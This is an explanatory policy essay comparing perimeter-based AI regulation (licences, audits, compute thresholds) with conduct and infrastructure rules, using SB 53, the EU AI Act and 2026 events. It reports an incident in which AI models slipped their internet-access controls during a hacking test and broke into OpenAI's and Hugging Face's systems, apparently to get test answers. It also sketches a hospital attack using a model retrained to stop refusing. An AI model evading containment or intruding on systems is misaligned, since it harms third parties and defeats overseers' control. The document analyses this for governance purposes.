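# Whether to Regulate AI by Its Perimeter or Its Mechanism

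## What it means to regulate a perimeter or a mechanism

Perimeter regulation means drawing a boundary around the most capable AI models, or around the companies that build them, and imposing licences, audits and tests on whatever falls inside. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, three US states (California, New York and Illinois) and the European Union have passed laws for the most capable models. Mechanism regulation means targeting the process by which AI does harm, whoever built the system. A government might, for instance, punish the harmful act or put duties on the companies whose computers the system runs on.

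Critics of a perimeter argue that models anyone can download and the software people build around them will always fall outside it. Its defenders reply that the newest dangers appear first inside a few companies, which a government can find and give orders to. Both sides are partly right, because an AI product has several parts that different people can own.

### How an AI product is put together

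An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Text or images pass through layers of simple calculating units to produce an answer, and the weights set how strongly each unit affects the next. A program, rather than a person, sets the weights during training by giving the model examples and adjusting the weights whenever the output is wrong.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. Pre-training, the expensive stage, uses billions or trillions of examples and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular jobs, with less computing and more human labour. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

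Lawmakers who want to single out the largest models usually use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). California's law, SB 53, has a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs, above which its rules apply.

Lawmakers hope to cover frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. After a series of workshops on frontier regulation, Toner and Fist pointed out that some people instead use "frontier" for any model above a fixed level of danger. Under the first definition, a model stops being a frontier model once better ones overtake it, even though it is no less dangerous than before. Toner and Fist still thought this moving definition was the more feasible basis for a law.

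A model on its own does very little. The software around it, the wrapper (also called a harness or scaffold), gives it instructions, tools and memory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. When the wrapper lets a model carry out many steps and act on other systems, the combination is an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes agents as making plans, adapting to uncertain results and acting on the world with little or no human oversight. They might create files, act on the web or hand tasks to other agents. A wrapper is ordinary software, and anyone can copy one once it is published.

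Finally, someone has to run the model. Many developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access, which lets them watch for misuse and cut customers off. Others publish the weights, creating what is called an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits these models with large benefits for research and business, particularly for groups with little money. It also warns that developers cannot recall them, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use them where nobody is monitoring.

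Capability can also move between models through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. Capability can grow through non-model gains as well, which are improvements that do not come from a better underlying model. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, a 2026 paper by Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, introduces the term and describes three sources: more computing when a model is used, better wrappers and tools, and access to restricted assets such as classified data.

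### The two kinds of rule

Perimeter regulation applies rules to whatever falls inside a defined boundary. SB 53, for example, counts a model as a frontier model if training it took more than 10^26 operations, and it places its strictest duties only on developers of such models with at least $500 million in revenue. Whether a product is harmful doesn't affect who has these duties, so a small company with a harmful product is exempt from them.

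Mechanism regulation targets the process by which AI capability turns into harm, regardless of who built the system or how large it is. It comes in two forms.

A conduct rule attaches duties or liability to an act or a harm, whatever tool the person used. Fraud law, for example, applies whether the fraudster or a chatbot wrote the email. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) observes that the law already forbids many of the harmful things people might do with AI, such as committing identity fraud or sharing sexual abuse images of children.

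An infrastructure rule places duties on services or equipment that a harmful act depends on, such as cloud computing or chips. For example, a government might require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. Such a rule needs a chokepoint, meaning a step that few parties control and that the activity cannot easily avoid. It also needs an addressable party, meaning an identifiable person or company that can receive an order and carry it out. Every kind of regulation needs an addressable party, but such parties are scarce.

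"Perimeter" and "mechanism" are labels for sorting proposals, not settled legal terms. "Regulatory perimeter" comes from finance, where HM Treasury (2025) uses it for the line around the financial activities for which a British firm needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The phrase was current after the 2008 financial crisis, when the G-20 governments asked for a review of how far financial regulation should extend. *The Perimeter of Financial Regulation* (Zanforlin, Tower and colleagues, 2009), written by International Monetary Fund staff, took up that request.

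The term "perimeter" is borrowed from financial regulation, where it depends on the activity, but in AI law it mostly depends on the size of a model or of the company behind it. The FCA explains that a person who asks ChatGPT or Claude about savings is not receiving regulated advice and has no recourse to the Financial Ombudsman, while a language model that a firm deploys specifically to give financial advice likely falls inside the perimeter. The same model could therefore be inside or outside the financial perimeter, depending on its use.

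Finance has a similar debate over "entity-based" and "activity-based" rules. An entity-based rule constrains a firm's activities in combination, as a bank's minimum capital requirement does. An activity-based rule constrains one activity by itself, such as handling payments. Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022), in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, complain that imprecise terms have marred the debate. They also conclude that the two types can reinforce each other, so the AI versions may be compatible too.

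### Models, companies and uses

Writers on AI law more often talk about regulating models, companies or uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe all three and give a bill or a draft clause for each.

Their example of a model rule is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that was vetoed. It would have required safety plans for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their example of a company rule is their own draft, which would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Their example of a use rule is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill. It would have required developers, distributors and larger business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affect people's access to things such as jobs, banking and health care.

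Rules based on the model and rules based on the company are both perimeter regulation. They differ in what they measure, and a single statute can use both measures, as SB 53 does.

Rules about how AI is used can fall on either side. A law that forbids a harmful act, with or without AI, is a conduct rule and belongs on the mechanism side. HB 1709 is harder to place. It targeted a particular harm, discrimination, wherever it might occur. But its duties would have applied before any harm occurred, to everyone within a category of AI use, with an exemption for small businesses. That category is also a perimeter, though a far wider one. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer might have needed an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees the advert. Rules about use can therefore be broad or burdensome, though their defenders often recommend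 them as narrow and light.

Infrastructure rules fit none of the three headings. Goemans and colleagues treat cloud companies as a separate level of governance, alongside models, systems, companies and agents.

Ball and Ramakrishnan distinguish what triggers a law from what the law then requires. "Perimeter" refers to the trigger. A statute could apply to any developer that has trained one model above 10^26 operations, and then regulate how that developer vets its staff and protects its secrets, which has little to do with the model. A second distinction is between developing AI and using it. A Hoover Institution paper argues that when people treat "regulate AI" as one project, the feasibility of rules on use makes rules on development seem more credible, though the paper finds those much harder to enforce. The warning is fair even if that analysis is wrong, and it also applies in reverse,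 since a government that can license five large developers may still be unable to police millions of users.

### A break-in at a hospital

Suppose an attacker downloads an open-weight model and retrains it slightly so that it stops refusing to help with hacking. The attacker puts the model inside an agent wrapper copied from a public website, rents a few servers, and directs the agent to attack a hospital's network. The agent finds an unpatched flaw, gets in, and locks the patient records.

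At least six parties were involved in this. In the table, a "frontier licence" means permission a developer must have before releasing a model above some threshold.

| Party | Frontier licence | Conduct rule | Infrastructure rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the original model | Yes, if the model or company was above the threshold | Only if the law makes developers liable for misuse they should have foreseen | No |
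| Website hosting the weights | No | Only if it knowingly helped | Perhaps, if the rule covers hosting |
| Author of the wrapper | No | Only if the author knowingly helped | No |
| Attacker | No | Yes, if the police can find and reach the person | Indirectly, through checks on customers |
| Cloud company renting out the servers | No | Only if it ignored clear warnings | Yes |
| Hospital | No | Perhaps, for careless security | No |

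The licence applies only to the developer, and only if the attacker's model was a frontier model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, so the attacker's model may never have qualified if "frontier" means the most capable models at the time. If it did, the regulator's best chance to act came before release, because the developer cannot shut down a model whose weights are public. A licence could have required the developer to test what the model does after someone deliberately retrains it for harm.

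Under European law, changing the model would not make the attacker a developer. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a person who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that means more than 3.3 × 10^25 operations, which would take a few rented servers many years. The Commission deliberately set a high threshold to exempt the many harmless modifications, but it also exempts the attacker's.

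The conduct rule applies directly to the attacker. Breaking into a hospital's computers is a crime in most countries, with or without AI. But somebody has to identify the attacker, who may live abroad, and by then the records are locked. Legislators could widen the rule to cover the wrapper's author or the original developer, but they would then have to decide what each of them ought to have foreseen. That is difficult with agents, since the companion report to the Singapore document finds that responsibility for them is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and that no single actor can guarantee safety.

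The infrastructure rule applies to the cloud company, which regulators can at least identify. Goemans and colleagues describe what such a company might do: verify its customers' identities, scan a selected part of their activity for signs of misuse, or look for unusual patterns in how much computing they use. They acknowledge that critics think identity checks conflict with privacy law, and that an attack may not use enough computing to stand out. Toner and Fist suggested checking only customers who use very large amounts of compute. That threshold would give the infrastructure rule its own perimeter, and a person with a few servers would fall outside it. An attacker with suitable hardware at home would avoid the cloud company altogether. The rule could also target the site hosting the weights. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, names GitHub and Hugging Face as the platforms that distribute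 such models, although copies can spread in other ways.

An attacker might instead pay for access to a closed model. Something close to this happened in the autumn of 2025, when a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate wrapper around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In such a case the developer can see the requests and close the accounts, so a duty on the developer to monitor for misuse can work while the harm is under way.

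### Where the positions part

The hospital case is a favourable example for critics of perimeters because it begins with an open-weight model. How typical it is depends partly on how fast capability spreads. If open-weight models trail the frontier by a year, testing at the frontier gives hospitals a year's warning of what attackers will have. If they trail by three months, hospitals barely have time to patch. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour rules for large developers, concede that such rules may not be adequate once dangerous capabilities are widespread. They also concede that they have no very good answer for the risks behind the frontier.

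People also disagree about how much users can add outside the model. Goemans and colleagues argue that regulators learn less from testing a model before release as more of the improvement comes from wrappers and from computation during use. They also report the objection that many of the most striking results came from good wrappers around frontier or near-frontier models, so the model may still be the best place to intervene.

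A numerical threshold that picks out the most dangerous models this year can later include ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, or miss capable ones as better methods let them stay below it. Mechanism regulation avoids this problem only as long as it has no threshold.

Geography partly determines whom a regulator can reach. The developer of an open-weight model may be in another country, and the attacker in a third. Cloud companies are easier to find, but an order to one of them doesn't affect what someone runs on a home computer.

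The drawbacks of each approach affect different people, which makes them hard to compare. Licences can protect established companies from new competitors. Rules on use can burden thousands of firms that have never trained a model, and monitoring cloud computing would intrude on customers who have done nothing wrong.

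## The case for licences, audits and thresholds at the frontier

Supporters of perimeter regulation know that it would not have reached the attacker in the hospital case. They favour it because of what it does reach, and their argument has four premises:

1. New dangerous capabilities appear first in the most capable models.
2. Only a few companies can build those models.
3. A government can find those companies, and they can pay for testing and oversight.
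4. Some of the possible harms are too large to correct afterwards.

They conclude that governments should put duties on these companies in advance, rather than wait for harm and then punish whoever caused it.

The argument for regulating before any harm occurs is that some harms cannot be reversed. Courts can deal with fraud after it happens by ordering the fraudster to repay the victim, but they cannot undo an epidemic that someone started with a model's help. The argument for licences also depends on the developers being few and rich, since no government could inspect a million of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms were producing frontier systems in 2025, and the cost of building such a system keeps poorer firms out.

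### The argument in 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) presents an early and detailed version of this case. Its 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper defines a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that could threaten public safety, for example by helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon.

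The case for these rules starts from how hard it is to know what a model can do. A model's average error falls steadily as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words, have sometimes appeared abruptly, though researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are. Users also find abilities that the developer missed. For instance, they discovered that models solved harder problems when asked to reason step by step.

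Developers also struggle to stop misuse once a model is on sale, because people keep finding ways around its refusals. Capabilities also spread beyond the companies that develop them. Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week people had posted them on public websites. At the time, the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, which meant that many more people could misuse a dangerous model than build one.

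Anderljung and colleagues concluded that rules for particular sectors would not address some of the worst risks. A regulator can supervise the hospitals and power stations that use AI, but criminals and hostile governments will not submit to it. The developer is easier to regulate and has the model before anyone else does.

The same paper acknowledged that no model then on the market appeared to have capabilities this severe. In 2023 the argument was a forecast.

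### Two events in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans, and had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their own software first.

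Outside tests are more credible than a developer's own because developers have reasons to overstate what their models can do. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

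These results support the premise that new dangers show up first at the frontier. But the gap between 16 and 22 steps looks more like fast progress than a sudden leap, so a regulator watching only for sudden leaps might have missed it.

The other event happened in July 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability. Several of the company's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, the company that hosts many open-weight models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model the company never intended to release. Nobody had told the models to attack another company, and OpenAI concluded that they did so largely to find answers to the test.

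Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI did not trace it to its own models until 20 July. An OpenAI team had seen some of the earlier behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious it was. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot", and Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) reported that it had prompted new calls for curbs on AI.

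A rule that takes effect when a product goes on sale would not have covered the incident, which involved no product, no customer and no misuse in the ordinary sense. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht objects to regulating AI through product law because it does not cover models that a company uses only internally. A licence required only for release would have had the same gap.

Both events happened at companies that test their models heavily and publish some of what they find. A similar danger at a less careful developer might have gone unnoticed, so the record probably overstates how much of the danger is at these companies. Leicht adds in *Locked Down* that the worst risks seem to come from the most safety-conscious places only because others do not yet have models this capable. On that view, the premise that new dangers appear first at the frontier is true, but it is weak evidence of where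 the danger will be later.

### From registration to a licence

Under the fullest version of frontier regulation, a company planning to train its largest model yet would deal with the regulator at several points.

A company would first register with the regulator, stating who it is and what it intends to train. Training compute is a convenient trigger because the company can estimate it before it starts. Anderljung and colleagues offered 10^26 operations as an example, the number California later adopted, and noted that a company able to afford so much computing can probably also afford to comply. Because better methods would get more capability out of the same compute, they suggested lowering the number by formula. For comparison, they pointed to the American programme for dangerous pathogens, under which most people who hold a listed pathogen or toxin must register with the government,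 undergo security checks and accept inspections.

The company would then report its safeguards, its test results and any accidents above a certain severity to the regulator. Legal protection for whistleblowers would give the regulator a second source of information. The regulator would have to guard all of this, since a file describing the weaknesses of every leading model would be a target for theft.

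The Hugging Face incident shows why the wording of a reporting duty matters. A duty to report serious accidents would have applied in July, after the damage. Only a duty to report near misses could have brought the May observations to a regulator, and only if OpenAI had recognised them as such. Voluntary disclosure came in stages. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) described growing calls for a fuller account three days after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's technical report appeared on 26 August, alongside an independent investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covered what the company had still not disclosed.

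Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to test the model before release. Developers would look for dangerous capabilities during training and immediately afterwards, and check how reliably the model does what its developer or user intends. Outside experts would test it too. A capability would count as dangerous only if access to the model made harm significantly more likely than it already was, so explaining a weapon no better than a library book does would not count.

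The results would then determine how the company could release the model:

- With no severe risk, frontier rules would add no restrictions.
- If the tests left real uncertainty, the company might have to watch how people used the model for a period such as 12 months, and keep the weights away from high-risk parties.
- If some uses were dangerous and others safe, it might have to check customers' identities and block particular uses.
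- If it could not control a severe risk, it should not release the model at all, and should consider deleting it.

Because users keep finding new ways to improve a model, the company would repeat a lighter version of the assessment regularly, perhaps every three months.

Testing can itself be dangerous. The models that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of this kind, and they were running without many of the safeguards on OpenAI's public products because the company wanted to measure their capabilities. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's usual wrapper and instructions could make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. This result is reassuring about ChatGPT, but it is much weaker evidence of what a thief could do with the weights, which is why testers remove the safeguards. A law that requires such tests should therefore also regulate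 how companies contain models during them.

Under a licensing rule, a company must wait for the regulator's permission, whereas a reporting rule lets it release its model unless the regulator intervenes. Anderljung and colleagues distinguished two types of licence. A licence to deploy is like drug approval, because the company must show that it has met the safety standards before it can sell. A licence to develop would apply before training, and might require protection against theft and a written risk assessment. Development licences are less common, but the United States requires special certification for experimental aircraft because a test flight can kill people. Only a development licence would have covered the research model in the Hugging Face incident.

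The 2023 paper reserved licences for the riskiest activities and said they might be excessive for the models of the day. It also warned that a regulator without enough experts would depend on the companies it regulates, and that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that hold the licences. However, governments can sometimes restrict releases even without a licensing law. Leicht writes that American officials told OpenAI to hold back a series of models in 2026 although no law gave them that authority.

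### What an auditor could find out

A developer that tests its own model has a reason to pass it. Independent auditors are meant to solve this problem, as they do for company accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI.

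The paper defines the frontier by capability. A general-purpose system belongs to it if its performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. This avoids counting operations, but the paper then concentrates on models whose weights are private, because open-weight models raise different problems of access and safeguards. The Singapore research agenda put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind, which would place many of the best of them inside this frontier, even though much of the auditing scheme would not fit them.

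The paper also counts a company as a developer if it significantly extends someone else's model, for instance by giving the model tools. A company that builds an ambitious wrapper around a model could therefore qualify, but one that only adds an existing model to its own product would not.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. The last column gives their forecasts from January 2026. For the two highest levels, they assumed that large investments would be made soon.

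| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the audit can establish | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | One system, queried from outside with its safety filters on or off, plus some documents and interviews | Whether there are glaring problems, if the company's statements are true | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Some of the inner workings of key systems, training records, past incidents, staff in several departments | Carelessness, selective test results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Early to mid-2026 |
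| AAL-3 | Several years | All models in full, and any process or decision | Subtle errors, and some deliberate deception | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | That the company is not hiding anything significant | Possibly late 2027 |

They think every frontier developer should begin with AAL-1, and that the few most advanced companies should soon move up to AAL-2.

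The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. But the company chose which system to show, and the auditor would not know if there was a second one. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model it is examining is the one customers use.

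An AAL-1 audit of ChatGPT would almost certainly have missed the risk that led to the Hugging Face incident, because the main model involved was not in ChatGPT. An AAL-2 audit would have had a better chance. It includes records of how the company allocates its computing power, which might have revealed the research model, and interviews in which somebody might have mentioned what happened in May. But less than two months separated the late-May observations from the break-in, so the audit would have needed lucky timing. The paper proposes auditing the whole company, including its internal use of AI, and letting findings expire when the facts behind them change. Continuous monitoring of that kind is mostly part of audit levels that did not yet exist.

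Companies will be reluctant to give outsiders this much access. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving to or from a job in the industry. A separate body would inspect the auditors, as one does for accounting firms in the United States.

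Careful audits cost money, which puts a company that pays for one at a disadvantage against a company that doesn't. This is a reason to make audits compulsory, or at least to have governments buy only from companies that pass them. Auditors also need a standard. Without a law or an agreed code, they can mainly check whether a company has kept its own promises, which may be weak.

### Drawing the line around companies

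If the greatest risks belong to a company as a whole, it makes sense for the law to apply to companies too. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who also contributed to the auditing paper, propose this. Their rules would apply once a company's research spending reached $1 billion a year, whatever its individual models are like.

Supporters of licences and audits compare AI developers to banks. Regulators supervise the bank itself because a decision in one department can make it unsafe overnight. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so they can approve it as a product. A widely used AI system is more like a bank than a drug, since new attacks on it keep appearing and the company keeps changing it.

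This answers several objections to model thresholds. A law that applies to each new model has to define a new model, which is difficult when developers constantly retrain, combine and repackage old ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a covered company regularly report any major new capabilities it has found, and report separately when it makes a decision likely to greatly increase capability or create a serious risk. These duties would apply whether or not the company called the result a new model.

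Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule would also cover small models. OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, the same month California's governor vetoed SB 1047. The model could beat many frontier models at coding, but Ball and Ramakrishnan thought it almost certainly fell below that bill's compute threshold. Their rule would have applied regardless of the model's size, because OpenAI would have been covered. For the same reason, it would not have mattered whether the model behind the Hugging Face incident was above any threshold, or whether OpenAI planned to sell it.

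Some dangers have little to do with any one model. A spy might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. A group of small models working together might do what none could do alone. A company-wide rule can cover all of these, and can also require a chief risk officer who reports to the board.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also considered a law that applies only to models with proven dangerous properties. They rejected it partly because it would reward companies for not looking for those properties. A spending trigger avoids that problem, since a company cannot escape it by running fewer tests.

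A billion dollars of spending is still a threshold, and somebody has to decide which spending counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to need updating less often than a compute threshold, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models. That seems plausible, but distillation could let a company reach a dangerous capability on a much smaller budget. A developer might also split itself into several firms to stay under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, and that the split would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier.

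The largest gap, which they concede, is danger from developers behind the frontier. They think strict limits on possessing and using very dangerous models might be conceivable if such models became common, but that these limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They have more confidence in strengthening hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure against attack, probably with the help of frontier models.

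### Warning and time

Critics conclude from this gap that a frontier rule regulates the wrong thing. Supporters reply that a rule can be useful even if it covers only the first appearance of a danger, because it gives everyone else advance warning. Anderljung and colleagues compared this to the practice of security researchers, who keep a software flaw secret for a while so that the company responsible can fix it. The flaw will become public eventually, but fewer people are exposed when it does.

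Project Glasswing was an attempt to let defenders find and fix software flaws before attackers had a similar tool. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, according to a follow-up, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier.

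Repairs were slower elsewhere. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. The number was low partly because many of the reports were recent, and some patches probably went uncounted. But a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. A head start helps less when the defenders are overworked volunteers, and licensing the developer does not change that.

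No law required Anthropic to hold the model back. The decision depended on one company's judgement, and a competitor with the same model might have sold it immediately, so it is weak evidence that companies can manage without a licence. Anthropic expected many companies to have equally capable models soon. A compulsory delay would bind every developer inside the perimeter, including those that would rather not wait.

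Frontier regulation would not bind developers outside its perimeter, so the length of the head start depends on how quickly they catch up. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that if millions of people could build frontier models, governments should put more effort into regulating their use and defending against them. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that open-source models would soon match the capabilities behind the Hugging Face break-in. A regulator that learns of a danger at the frontier may therefore have only months to warn others.

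## How frontier rules have worked in the European Union and the United States

No perimeter law in the European Union, California, New York or Illinois requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The Trump administration came closest to licensing in June 2026, when it held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI without a licensing law.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which roughly means those as capable as the best models available. Capability is hard to measure, so Article 51 presumes that a model meets this standard if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced models, as Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving.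 Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The European Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the category, for instance after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment of its threshold, so changing it would take a new law.

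A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It then has four further duties under Article 55:

- test the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model against theft

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. It concentrates on four dangers: loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, but the duties in the Act still apply to it.

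The Act lets a developer release a model without waiting for approval. After release, the Commission can demand documents, run its own tests, and order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but under the Act's timetable the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In early December 2026, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, and they did not yet cover many of the older models.

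The Act exempts developers who release open-weight models under a free licence from some of the paperwork it requires for general-purpose models, unless the model has systemic risk. But an order to withdraw an open-weight model would accomplish little, and most people who modify one take on no duties of their own.

The Act also leaves a gap before release. It applies to models on the European market, and OpenAI never planned to sell the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, so the Act probably did not cover that model.

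The Act also regulates uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those rules because the technical standards were not ready. The duties on frontier developers had already started on schedule. This is modest evidence for the claim, made by supporters of a perimeter, that a few large developers are easier to regulate than everybody who uses AI.

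### California, New York and Illinois

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models and applied only where the computing had cost at least $100 million, but according to Maldonado, amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's wording. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same thresholds, so the three states' laws now have almost the same scope.

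| | EU AI Act | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York), as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations, as a presumption | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for the strictest duties | None | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
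| Largest penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start of duties | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Under SB 53, any developer above the training threshold must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer that also has more than $500 million in revenue must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risks it finds in its internal use of its models. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, and the state's attorney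 general can sue for penalties.

SB 53's penalties are small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and the leading developers take in far more. The law therefore relies mostly on publicity and on companies' wish to avoid being caught making a false statement.

SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident. When a developer loses control of a model, the law counts it as a critical safety incident if somebody dies or suffers an injury, and nobody did. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this greatly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception. OpenAI's models got around their controls during a hacking test, and lawyers could argue about whether that test was designed to provoke what happened.

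SB 53 has also come up in a class action in San Francisco that accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-crime statute, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The suit cites SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying that the models acted on their own. The main claim is based on the computer-crime statute, a conduct rule that would apply to any hacker, and the frontier law is secondary.

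Defenders of SB 53 see it mainly as a way to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a dilemma for legislators, who may entrench bad rules if they act early and may leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose their reasoning, and gives officials some power to check it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also favors starting with compulsory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

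The Carnegie report appeared in November 2026, over ten months after SB 53 took effect. It described basic choices California still had to make, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. It also said the state needed better ways to evaluate models and to ensure it learned of serious incidents. One of its authors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers now works at OpenAI. Few people understand frontier models well enough to regulate them, and the companies that build the models also want to hire those people.

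### Washington's restrictions on releases

In April 2026 Anthropic's account of what Mythos Preview could do alarmed the federal government. President Trump responded with an executive order on 2 June. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe its procedure in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*. Agencies had 60 days to develop classified tests of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model could give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. The developer and the government would together choose "trusted partners" as the first customers.

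This perimeter depends on a dangerous ability, while the state laws depend on training compute. It could therefore include a small model that is very good at hacking. But the tests are secret, so outsiders cannot check which models the perimeter covers, and a developer may have trouble predicting whether it will cover their next model.

The order described all this as voluntary and stated that nothing in it authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Levi and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, still advised developers to plan for the delay. Companies that stayed out might find it harder to win government contracts or get early access to federal cybersecurity resources.

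The same order contained some mechanism regulation. It directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing criminal statutes.

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Export controls restrict what a company can supply to foreigners, and a service open to the public will have foreign users, which may be why Americans lost access too.

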